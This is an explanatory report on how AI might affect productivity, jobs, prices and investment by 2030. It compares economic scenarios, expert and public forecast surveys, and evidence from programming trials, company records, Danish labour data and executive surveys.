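Schools have similar limits. AI can prepare exercises, explain a maths problem in several ways and give students feedback at any hour. Teachers remain responsible for marks and for the children in the room, who need an adult present however good the software is. CFG expected universities to begin testing AI assistants that coach students in real time by early 2026. Teachers already use chatbots such as Claude to plan lessons.

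Students can change how they do homework in a week, but exams and curricula change slowly. Teachers may therefore use some of the time AI saves them to give oral exams and supervise writing, and so find out what students can do without AI. This work would be necessary but would not show up as higher productivity.

### Science

Epoch AI expects AI to make researchers at least 10–20% more productive at work that needs no experiments. This minimum comes from early trials of programming assistants, so it is probably too low for today's models. A whole laboratory would gain less, because experiments would take as long as before. If scientists spend half their time at a desk and do that work 20% faster, their output rises by 1/(0.5/1.2 + 0.5) = 1.09 times, or 9%. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, output would only double.

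How quickly scientists can trust AI's results depends on how they check them. A computer can check a formal proof, but a prediction about how a drug binds to a protein needs a laboratory experiment. Epoch AI considers the error rates and the shortage of experimental data serious obstacles in that field. AI could also help chemists find promising molecules much faster without shortening the time it takes to test them in patients.

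Weather forecasting is a rare field in which AI has already overcome most of these obstacles. According to Epoch AI, AI methods can beat traditional ones at ranges from hours to weeks and are cheap to run. Meteorologists can compare each forecast with those of older physical models, and later with the actual weather. The AI methods still have trouble with rare events because there are few past examples.

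Researchers remain responsible for what they publish, and reading takes time. If AI doubles the number of mathematical papers but the number of qualified referees stays the same, the queue for review grows. Computer-checked proofs would shorten the queue, but mathematicians would have to change how they write proofs, and somebody would still have to decide which results matter.

### Hiring and first jobs

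Gradual adoption can reduce hiring long before it causes layoffs. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month and look for another. In the office of 100, that is about 26 people between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. To shrink by 2.4 workers, the office only has to leave one in eleven of those jobs unfilled. Under the substantial inputs it would leave nearly half unfilled, still without dismissing anyone. (Real offices also lose people who go straight to another employer, so they could shrink even more easily.)

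New graduates would be affected first. Suppose half of the 26 replacements would normally be people in their first job, and the office makes all its cuts among them. It then hires about 11 beginners instead of 13, a fall of 18%, while its total staff falls by 2.4%. A small fall in the number of office jobs can therefore mean far fewer openings for new entrants. The evidence from employment statistics on whether this has begun for young workers is disputed.

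Employers have a reason to cut junior jobs in particular, since beginners do much of the routine drafting and checking that AI does well. But beginners also learn by doing this work. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money in 2027 but may have nobody ready to become a partner in 2037. A firm can hope to hire experienced people from its competitors, but that won't work if the competitors have also stopped training beginners.

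Pay changes differently in the two scenarios. In Co-Pilot Economy, AI raises the performance of weaker workers, and pay gaps between middle- and high-skilled workers narrow slightly. In Stalled Progress, wages come under pressure while scarce experts gain bargaining power. In a World Economic Forum survey of more than 10,000 executives, 54% expected AI to displace many jobs, 24% expected it to create many, and only 12% expected higher wages. The survey dates from 2024, before agents were widely used, and it records opinions about the direction of change but not its size.

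People who keep their jobs would also do different work. In both slow British scenarios, many cognitive workers supervise several agents for much of the day and spend more time deciding what problem to solve and whether the answer is right. This may suit a senior analyst with a tedious reporting job, but it may suit a translator much less if the work becomes correcting machine translations at a lower rate per page.

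### Prices and benefits outside GDP

In the same survey, 45% of executives expected AI to raise profit margins and 30% expected it to make goods and services more affordable. Competition should push firms to pass some of the savings on to customers, but in the modest scenario the savings are small. A total factor productivity gain of 0.7% by 2030 would lower average costs by about 0.7%, which ordinary inflation of 2% a year would offset in about four months.

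A few markets would change much more than the average. Prices for simple translations, stock illustrations and small programs could fall steeply, while rents and restaurant prices hardly changed. Threshold participants expected digital and knowledge-based services to get cheaper first.

GDP can also miss a gain or record it as a loss. Suppose a tenant pays a lawyer $200 to explain a lease, and the next year gets an equally good answer from a free chatbot. The tenant is $200 better off, but spending on legal advice has fallen by $200, and GDP falls too unless the tenant spends the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate the value of such household uses.

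Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. If AI saves a nurse an hour of paperwork and the nurse spends it with patients, the hospital treats the same number of people with the same staff. Patients may be much better off, but the usual measures of output do not change. Storm warnings are free to the public, and statisticians generally value the government agency that issues them by what it costs to run, so GDP does not rise when a more accurate warning helps a family leave in time.

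AI also makes it worth producing things for very small markets. In Plateau, volunteers adapt open-weight models to small languages and local communities that large companies neglect. A textbook in a language with 50,000 speakers has few buyers, so its effect on GDP is tiny, but it may matter a great deal to its readers.

Two rough calculations suggest how large such benefits could be. In the experiment behind Acemoglu's welfare calculation, college students valued TikTok or Instagram at an average of $53 a month. If 100 million Americans valued a free chatbot as much, the benefit would be 100 million × $53 × 12, or about $64 billion a year. If the same number of people each saved an hour a week at home, and an hour was worth $15 to them, the benefit would be $78 billion a year.

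Both figures are about 0.2–0.3% of US GDP, compared with a GDP gain of 1.6% in the modest scenario. The inputs are guesses, and a service that helps someone catch a serious illness could be worth far more than the time it saves. Still, household benefits would have to be several times larger than these estimates to turn modest gains into a substantial boost.

Some popular products may also do harm. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and therapy and have less motivation to form relationships with people. Users may be willing to pay a lot for such a product partly because they find it hard to stop using it.

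### What slow gains would mean for AI companies and their investors

AI companies have to commit to chips and data centers years before they know how much customers will pay. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that leading developers' revenue was tripling each year and chipmakers' valuations implied AI revenue of more than $1 trillion a year.

Suppose the industry plans for revenue to double every year, from $30 billion in 2025 to $960 billion in 2030, and commits to spending half that amount on computing. The table shows what happens if it builds the computers but revenue grows more slowly.

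| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue in 2030 | Left after $480 billion of computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $960 billion | $480 billion |
| 75% | $492 billion | $12 billion |
| 50% | $228 billion | −$252 billion |

Growth of 50% a year would be exceptional in almost any other industry, but in this one it would mean very large losses. Companies would foresee the shortfall and cancel some orders, which would reduce the losses. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, and lenders expect repayment on the original schedule.

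Falling prices make it harder for AI companies to increase revenue. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance from leading models had fallen at least tenfold a year. If competition forces companies to pass on all of those savings, customers have to buy at least ten times as much AI each year to keep revenue level. The share of working hours that Americans spent using AI rose by only about half between 2024 and 2026. Revenue can grow much faster than that only if people pay for better models or run agents for long periods, which is why agents matter so much to investors.

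In Slow Burn, the correction comes in 2028. Credit tightens, many start-ups fail and British firms invest less, but large technology companies survive and there is no recession. Open Frontier also has a correction in 2028, but there it happens because customers switch to cheap open-weight models. In Plateau, AI shares plunge after an expensive training run disappoints. The World Economic Forum's scenarios put the crash in the mid-2020s, although investment in AI was still growing rapidly at the end of 2026.

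These scenarios may understate the effects on everyone else. Even a fairly mild recession could temporarily erase the modest scenario's entire gain. Much depends on who bears the losses. Shareholders who lose money spend somewhat less, but banks and insurers that lose money may stop lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

If AI investment crashed, users would keep most of what it had produced. Open-weight models would still run, and new owners would buy bankrupt companies' computers at lower prices. CFG compares this to the dot-com crash, after which the internet kept spreading. The comparison is imperfect because the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s stayed useful for decades, while chips become obsolete within a few years, so a long slump would leave less usable hardware.

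### Why it could still feel very different from 2022

The internet changed daily life a great deal but had no lasting effect on productivity growth. The productivity boom that came with it was over by 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale. Most people started carrying phones with maps, cameras and social media during the years of slow productivity growth that followed, so productivity figures alone would be a poor guide to how much daily life changed.

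Epoch AI expects AI to be at least as important as the internet by 2030, and Anthropic uses the same comparison for its modest scenario. These views are compatible because Epoch AI is describing the technology's place in people's lives and work, while Anthropic is describing its effect on GDP. The Government Office for Science says that if the obstacles to adoption in the Slow Burn scenario persist, AI's economic legacy could resemble that of information technology in the 1990s.

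Even in that scenario, a person from 2022 would find 2030 strange. An office worker starts the day by reading what several agents did overnight. A teenager asks an AI companion for advice about a friend. Nobody trusts a video of a politician until a reliable source has confirmed it. Hostile governments use agents to talk to voters individually, and parties win votes by campaigning against AI. CFG argues that even wide use of existing systems would change work and culture so much that no scenario amounts to business as usual.

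Harmful uses may also spread faster than productive ones, because criminals do not need the approval, training and new procedures that a hospital needs before it can use an agent safely. Open Frontier has the same models as Slow Burn, but criminals and governments use open-weight versions to automate cyberattacks that last for weeks, and defenders cannot keep up. Cautious adoption by most firms would do little to prevent these attacks, because attackers can use the models regardless of how quickly firms adopt them.

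## What economists, AI experts and forecasters expect, and why they disagree

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 study by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and thirteen co-authors, gave all respondents the same descriptions of AI in 2030 and asked how the US economy would do under each. Most published forecasts, by contrast, come from people who built a model and chose what kind of AI to put into it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the study collected answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

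### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. AI counts as capable of something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
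| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Years of research done in months or days |
| Business | Tops up an online grocery order | Manages complex business roles | Runs a company as well as a competent chief executive |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people, and drive taxis anywhere people can | Help in any home or factory in the world |

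By December 2026, AI had passed the slow milestone for software. The best models finish week-long tasks half the time in METR's tests, which is still well short of finishing almost all five-day jobs. AI is closer to the rapid description in mathematics, where it has proved famous conjectures. Robots are much further behind, and robo-taxis still cannot drive everywhere people can.

Respondents had to choose the description that would fit best overall at the end of 2030. With four years left, the slow description looks likely only if weaker progress in robotics and laboratory work lowers the average.

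### Big advances in AI, small changes in growth

On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They therefore saw a 61% chance that AI would be at least an effective collaborator in most fields by 2030. Yet the median economist expects GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, close to its recent rate.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | GDP growth, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
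|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' figures fit together. Their median growth forecasts are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighted by the chances they gave:

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

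Even 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the researchers compared. Those eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

The growth figures are averages from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so they end almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. They also include 2025 and 2026, which are nearly over. If growth in those two years was an ordinary 2.4%, an average of 3.3% requires about 3.9% a year in the remaining three.

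Based on the index numbers published by Korinek and colleagues, growth over the same five years averages about 2.3% in their modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 8% in the extreme one. The economists' overall forecast is therefore closest to the modest scenario, and even their forecast for rapid AI progress is below the substantial one. If progress is rapid, the median economist sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 5.5% and the median AI expert sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 6.5%, both below the 8% in the extreme scenario.

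Economists expect labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year, or 3.2% if AI progress is rapid. They expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 61% at the start of 2030, or to about 59% if progress is rapid. They expect unemployment of 5% or 6%, well below the 10–20% that Dario Amodei has warned of.

### The reasons they gave

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to hold growth back, and some thought the time it takes to build power stations and data centres would limit it. In the rapid scenario, a few thought that social unrest, a mass exit from work or a catastrophe caused by AI could lower GDP.

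One economist who forecast 4% growth thought AI would add about two points, some of which would offset ageing, climate damage and political instability. Economists who forecast growth near the trend may therefore expect a larger effect from AI than their forecasts suggest. But the official forecasts of about 2% already allow for an ageing population, so such offsets explain only part of why most economists' forecasts are so close to the official ones.

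People with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates. The survey displayed those rates prominently next to each question, and Karger and his co-authors concede that this may have kept answers too close to past growth.

The sample is also a weakness. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and about a third were based in North America. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference, but such adjustments can't account for how the people who declined would have answered.

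### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Published forecasts support this. In Cunningham's collection of forecasts, Acemoglu has AI affecting 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh have it doing all tasks within twenty, so their growth figures differ.

Karger and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion by separating the sources of disagreement between forecasts. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, so their overall forecasts are 2.1% and 2.5%. The 0.4-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

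Suppose both give rapid progress a 25% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.25% and 3.25%, and they differ only because the two disagree about how rapid progress would affect growth. Each is also unsure of their own estimate. The one who expects 3%, for example, might consider anything from 1% to 5% plausible. The study measures both the disagreement and the uncertainty with the variance, a standard measure of spread.

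| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts of GDP growth, 2025–29 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI | 79% |
| Disagreement about growth, for a given level of AI | 16% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty that each economist acknowledges. The rest comes from disagreement among them, nearly all of it about how a given level of AI would affect growth.

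Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, but this has little effect on their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so this 13-point difference changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario vary much more, from 2.9% at the lower quartile to 4.5% at the upper.

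Disagreement about AI matters little here because these economists expect AI to have little effect on growth, which is the main weakness of the result. If they all expected rapid progress to bring 15% growth, the same difference in the odds they give it would change their forecasts by 1.7 percentage points. The study's appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters who expect rapid progress to bring growth of 8% and 6%. In that example, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11% of the spread and disagreement about its effects for only 3%, as Cunningham would predict.

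Respondents could also interpret the same label differently. "Rapid" has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI just past the threshold and another something far beyond it. The method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The researchers doubt that this happened often, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

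Some respondents may not have pictured the scenario at all. Respondents had about eight hours for the whole survey, while Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks that "things would go bananas".

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a shorter version of the survey to a different group of experts. Its 54 economists gave a median 20% chance of rapid AI progress, twice the figure in the main study, but their overall growth forecast was still 2.5%. Its 51 computer scientists expected 5% growth if progress was rapid, and a quarter of them expected more than 9%. Computer scientists presumably know more about what AI could do after rapid progress, and economists know more about what slows an economy down, but neither group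 has seen an economy with AI that advanced.

### Why the answer may depend on the date

Both sides could be right about different periods. Before 2030, slow adoption limits what even very capable AI can do to GDP, so forecasters who agree about the technology can still disagree about how fast firms will adopt it. Over several decades, firms have time to adapt, and the outcome depends much more on whether AI can eventually do nearly all work. The joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and some of the people behind *AI 2027* fits this pattern, since they agreed about early 2029 but not about the years after it.

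The survey's forecasts for 2050 are only weak evidence against this, because the three scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Disagreement about AI progress still accounts for just 0.3% of the spread in the economists' 2050 forecasts. But if two economists agree about AI in 2030 and disagree about AI in 2040, their growth forecasts for 2050 will differ, and the method will attribute the difference to their views on economics. One respondent expected AI to be equally capable by 2050 in all three scenarios. The study is therefore good evidence only about what divides economists over this decade.

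### What American adults expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much workers would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They did not ask for GDP forecasts, but ran each person's answers through their own economic model.

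In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, slightly above the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ran from 3% to 19%. In its public summary, Anthropic gives the typical figure as 10% and says about a tenth of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. Opinions vary widely. About 30% think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% think it will at least halve the time. Twelve percent say AI can already make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, and 40% say it never will.

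A GDP gain of 8.6% implies average growth of about 3.7% a year from the start of 2025. When Karger's team asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.4%. The two surveys reached different people at different times, but much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. People who see a chart of past growth start from the trend, while people asked about tasks start by thinking about AI, and growth is then calculated from their answers using a model.

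The 8.6% figure is a better guide to what Americans think of AI than to what they expect from the economy, partly because some of its optimism comes from the model. The model assumes that capital is fairly plentiful and that there is no recession, and the researchers took every input the survey did not cover from their substantial scenario. The figure is also based on only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions.

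### What investors seem to expect

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour might be more informative than a survey. Interest rates are the simplest place to look. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person

Here γ measures how much people dislike having less now and more later. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1%, consumption growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 15% implies 16%. If investors were sure of three years of 2% growth followed by seven years of 15% growth, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 12% a year above inflation. In 2025, inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds paid around 2% above inflation.

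Bond investors as a group were therefore not confident of explosive growth. But a one-in-ten chance of it would raise the interest rate by only about 0.9 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing. Workers who fear losing their jobs may also save more, which pushes rates down. Korinek and colleagues leave this formula out of their model and note that including it could raise the return to capital substantially.

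Share prices are harder to interpret. Suppose a company earns $1 a share and its profits grow by 2% a year forever. Investors who require a 7% return will pay 1 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02) = $20. If AI raises profit growth to 3%, the share is worth $25. But if faster economic growth also raises the required return to 8%, the price goes back to $20.

In late 2025, the Clark Center, which polls economists, noted that the S&P 500 index of US shares had risen by around 15% that year, largely on hopes for AI. In the example, a rise of that size requires only about 0.65 percentage points of extra profit growth. Companies could also earn those profits by paying lower wages or winning customers from other companies, without raising GDP.

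Investment plans are more revealing, and they make more sense if managers expect gains larger than the modest scenario's, though managers can be wrong. The same page reports that the largest technology companies planned to spend around $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it has to earn about $1.3 trillion a year. The modest scenario would add about $0.5 trillion to US GDP. World output is roughly four times America's, so the same percentage gain across the world would be worth about $2 trillion. The companies sell worldwide, but they would still need to capture about two-thirds of that gain.

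The best performers on forecasting platforms offer little independent evidence. The study's superforecasters earned the title either in a tournament run by a US intelligence agency or on the platform Good Judgment Open, and their overall growth forecast is 2.5%, the same as the economists'.

### How good past forecasts of AI have been

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on the Karger study, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year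 before.

Some well-known forecasts have overestimated AI's effects on work, including Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. These few cases are not a systematic record, but they fit the economists' expectation that the technology will advance quickly while the economy changes slowly.

Growth forecasts look more reliable, mainly because American growth has been so steady. A forecaster who always predicts the trend will be right in most years but will miss every break from it. Superforecasters proved their accuracy on questions about world politics over several years. That record is a reason to take their forecasts for 2030 seriously, but it is little evidence of how accurate they will be about 2050. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, called for more forecasts of economic impacts and better measures of what AI can do. The Karger study provides such forecasts, and they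 are precise enough to score.

One forecast can already be compared with data. The median economist expects workers to use generative AI in 10.1% of working hours at the start of 2030, or 24.2% if progress is rapid. If the share keeps growing at its pace since 2024, it will be a little under 11% by then. AI is ahead of the slow scenario in software and mathematics, but its use is growing about as fast as the economists expected.

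## How much AI saves on real work, from single tasks to whole firms

In single-task experiments, people who use AI often finish 20–50% sooner, but most executives report that AI has not changed their firm's productivity. Growth by 2030 depends on how much of the time saved on tasks turns into higher productivity for whole firms, because GDP counts finished goods and services, not how quickly people complete the tasks involved.

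### Early trials in customer support and programming

The 14% gain in customer support that Acemoglu used is the average increase in problems resolved per hour in a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They studied about 5,000 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the agent chose whether to use them. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced, whose habits the assistant had largely learned to copy.

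A resolved problem is a finished product, so no later stage of the work could swallow the gain. Few office jobs are like that.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports the largest early trials in programming. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random selection of their developers a tool that completes lines of code as they type. Among the 4,867 developers studied, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The estimate is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

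Both results are now dated because they are about tools that suggested the next sentence or line of code, while today's agents take on whole assignments.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

METR ran a stricter test in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

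METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time and the new recruits in 4% less, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

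The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date for AI in 2026. It remains the best evidence that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, which matters because most of the newer figures are self-reported.

In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value were lower, with AI making their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Respondents put this figure at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 times by March 2027.

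Speed and value gains differ because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. Suppose a researcher's time is normally worth $100 an hour to a project. With AI, she builds an interactive chart worth $150 in one hour instead of ten. She has worked ten times as fast but produced only 1.5 times as much value as in a normal hour. Without AI, she would not have built the chart, because ten hours of her time are worth $1,000.

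Even the value figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

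METR also had a language model estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, as Anthropic did with Claude conversations. Across 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, for much the same reason as with the chart. Epoch AI likewise says of its own estimates for programmers that nobody would have paid to have some of the code written by hand, so the hours it would have taken exaggerate what AI added.

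### From lines of code to finished software

Software is the best place to follow a productivity gain through the stages of production, because programmers leave a record of each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool with a similar developer's output one year earlier.

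The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved batch of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a program, usually after a colleague has reviewed them.

| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
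| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears before the software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of weak links that Charles Jones describes in the whole economy. Somebody still has to review the code and decide when a program is ready, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. The team estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human work, below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, making half of the work free at an elasticity of 0.25 would raise output by only 26%.

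The gain shrinks again when the software reaches users. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly in the Google Play Store. But the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

Some of the increase at the top of the table is probably not due to AI. Developers tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at tools unrelated to AI. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software, and by 14% after they bought a GitHub subscription. These increases are small compared with 180%, but they make it less certain that a 30% rise in releases is due to AI.

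The averages also give as much weight to a hobbyist as to a professional. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

The data on agents end in December 2025. Among early adopters of Anthropic's Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply when a better model came out that November, so the figures in the first rows of the table would probably be higher today. It is less clear whether releases have increased at the same rate.

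### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed a month. The company paid for AI tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

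The company came close to its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. That figure compares developers with colleagues in the same month, so it excludes anything that raised everyone's output together, possibly including better models.

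In the study by He and colleagues, the additional pull requests were larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. If employees had been splitting their work to raise a count they knew managers were watching, the pull requests would probably have been smaller. Longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers, but developers working on the company's oldest code gained hardly anything.

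The increase left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests to check. An engineer who used to review ten changes a week at half an hour each would need another five hours to review twice as many. Reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, but design mistakes can take years to cause trouble.

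He and his colleagues consider this company close to a best case because it sold software, wanted the change and spent freely. Even so, a gain of half to double took most of a year. The same timetable would be optimistic for an insurer or a hospital.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

The widest evidence on AI's effects outside software comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from eleven occupations that suit AI chatbots, such as accounting, teaching, journalism and programming.

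Chatbot users already earned more than similar non-users before ChatGPT was released, and the two groups' pay and hours moved together afterward. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction over two years. They also found no effect for daily users or for people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and shed staff at the same rate as those that didn't. Fewer young people now work in the occupations most exposed to AI in Denmark, as in the United States, but the decline was no larger at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

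Pay did rise for the small group of chatbot users who changed occupation, which users were more likely to do than non-users. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI may have helped them get better jobs by supplying knowledge they lacked, but people who have just changed jobs may also have more reason to consult a chatbot.

An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported that chatbots saved their users 3% of their time on average, a little over an hour a week. If employers had passed all of that saving on to workers, pay would have risen by 3%. The study would have detected a rise of that size, but not a rise of 1%. It also does not measure output, because the researchers had company accounts only up to 2022. The Danish records are therefore strong evidence that early chatbots did not change pay or hours, but much weaker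 evidence that they did not change productivity. The records also end in December 2024, before agents were widely used.

Saved time mostly went into other work. Of the chatbot users, 85% moved some of it to other tasks, about 30% spent longer on the same task and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of the other work existed only because of AI. Many teachers, for example, now spend time looking for homework that AI wrote. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, 17% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% at workplaces that did not. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace.

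### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. Nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or on the number of employees. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which is at the upper end of modest gains.

American finance chiefs were more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them between November 2025 and January 2026. On average they said that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3% in 2026. But their answers about how much AI had changed their revenue and staff numbers imply a much smaller gain for 2025, of about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and about 0.4%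 in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags because better quality takes time to turn into sales. Another possible explanation is that finance chiefs overestimate AI's effect, as METR's programmers did. The finance chiefs expected the implied gain to roughly double in 2026, and to exceed 2% in finance and skilled services. If revenue catches up as they forecast, that would support the first explanation.

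Small gains can still justify the expense. The median firm in the survey had revenue of $46 million and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A 0.4% rise in revenue would bring such a firm $184,000, so AI could pay for itself even if most of the extra revenue went to other costs.

Surveys from the autumn of 2026 show the same gap between what staff and companies report. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) contrasts that share with the 37% of companies that see the benefit in their profits. AI can save a firm money without raising its profits, since competition can force the firm to pass the savings on to customers. According to Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, only 3% of organisations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings from AI. That figure depends on how ambitious the goals were.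 The software company that wanted to double its output would have counted as missing its goal for most of the year in which its output rose fastest.

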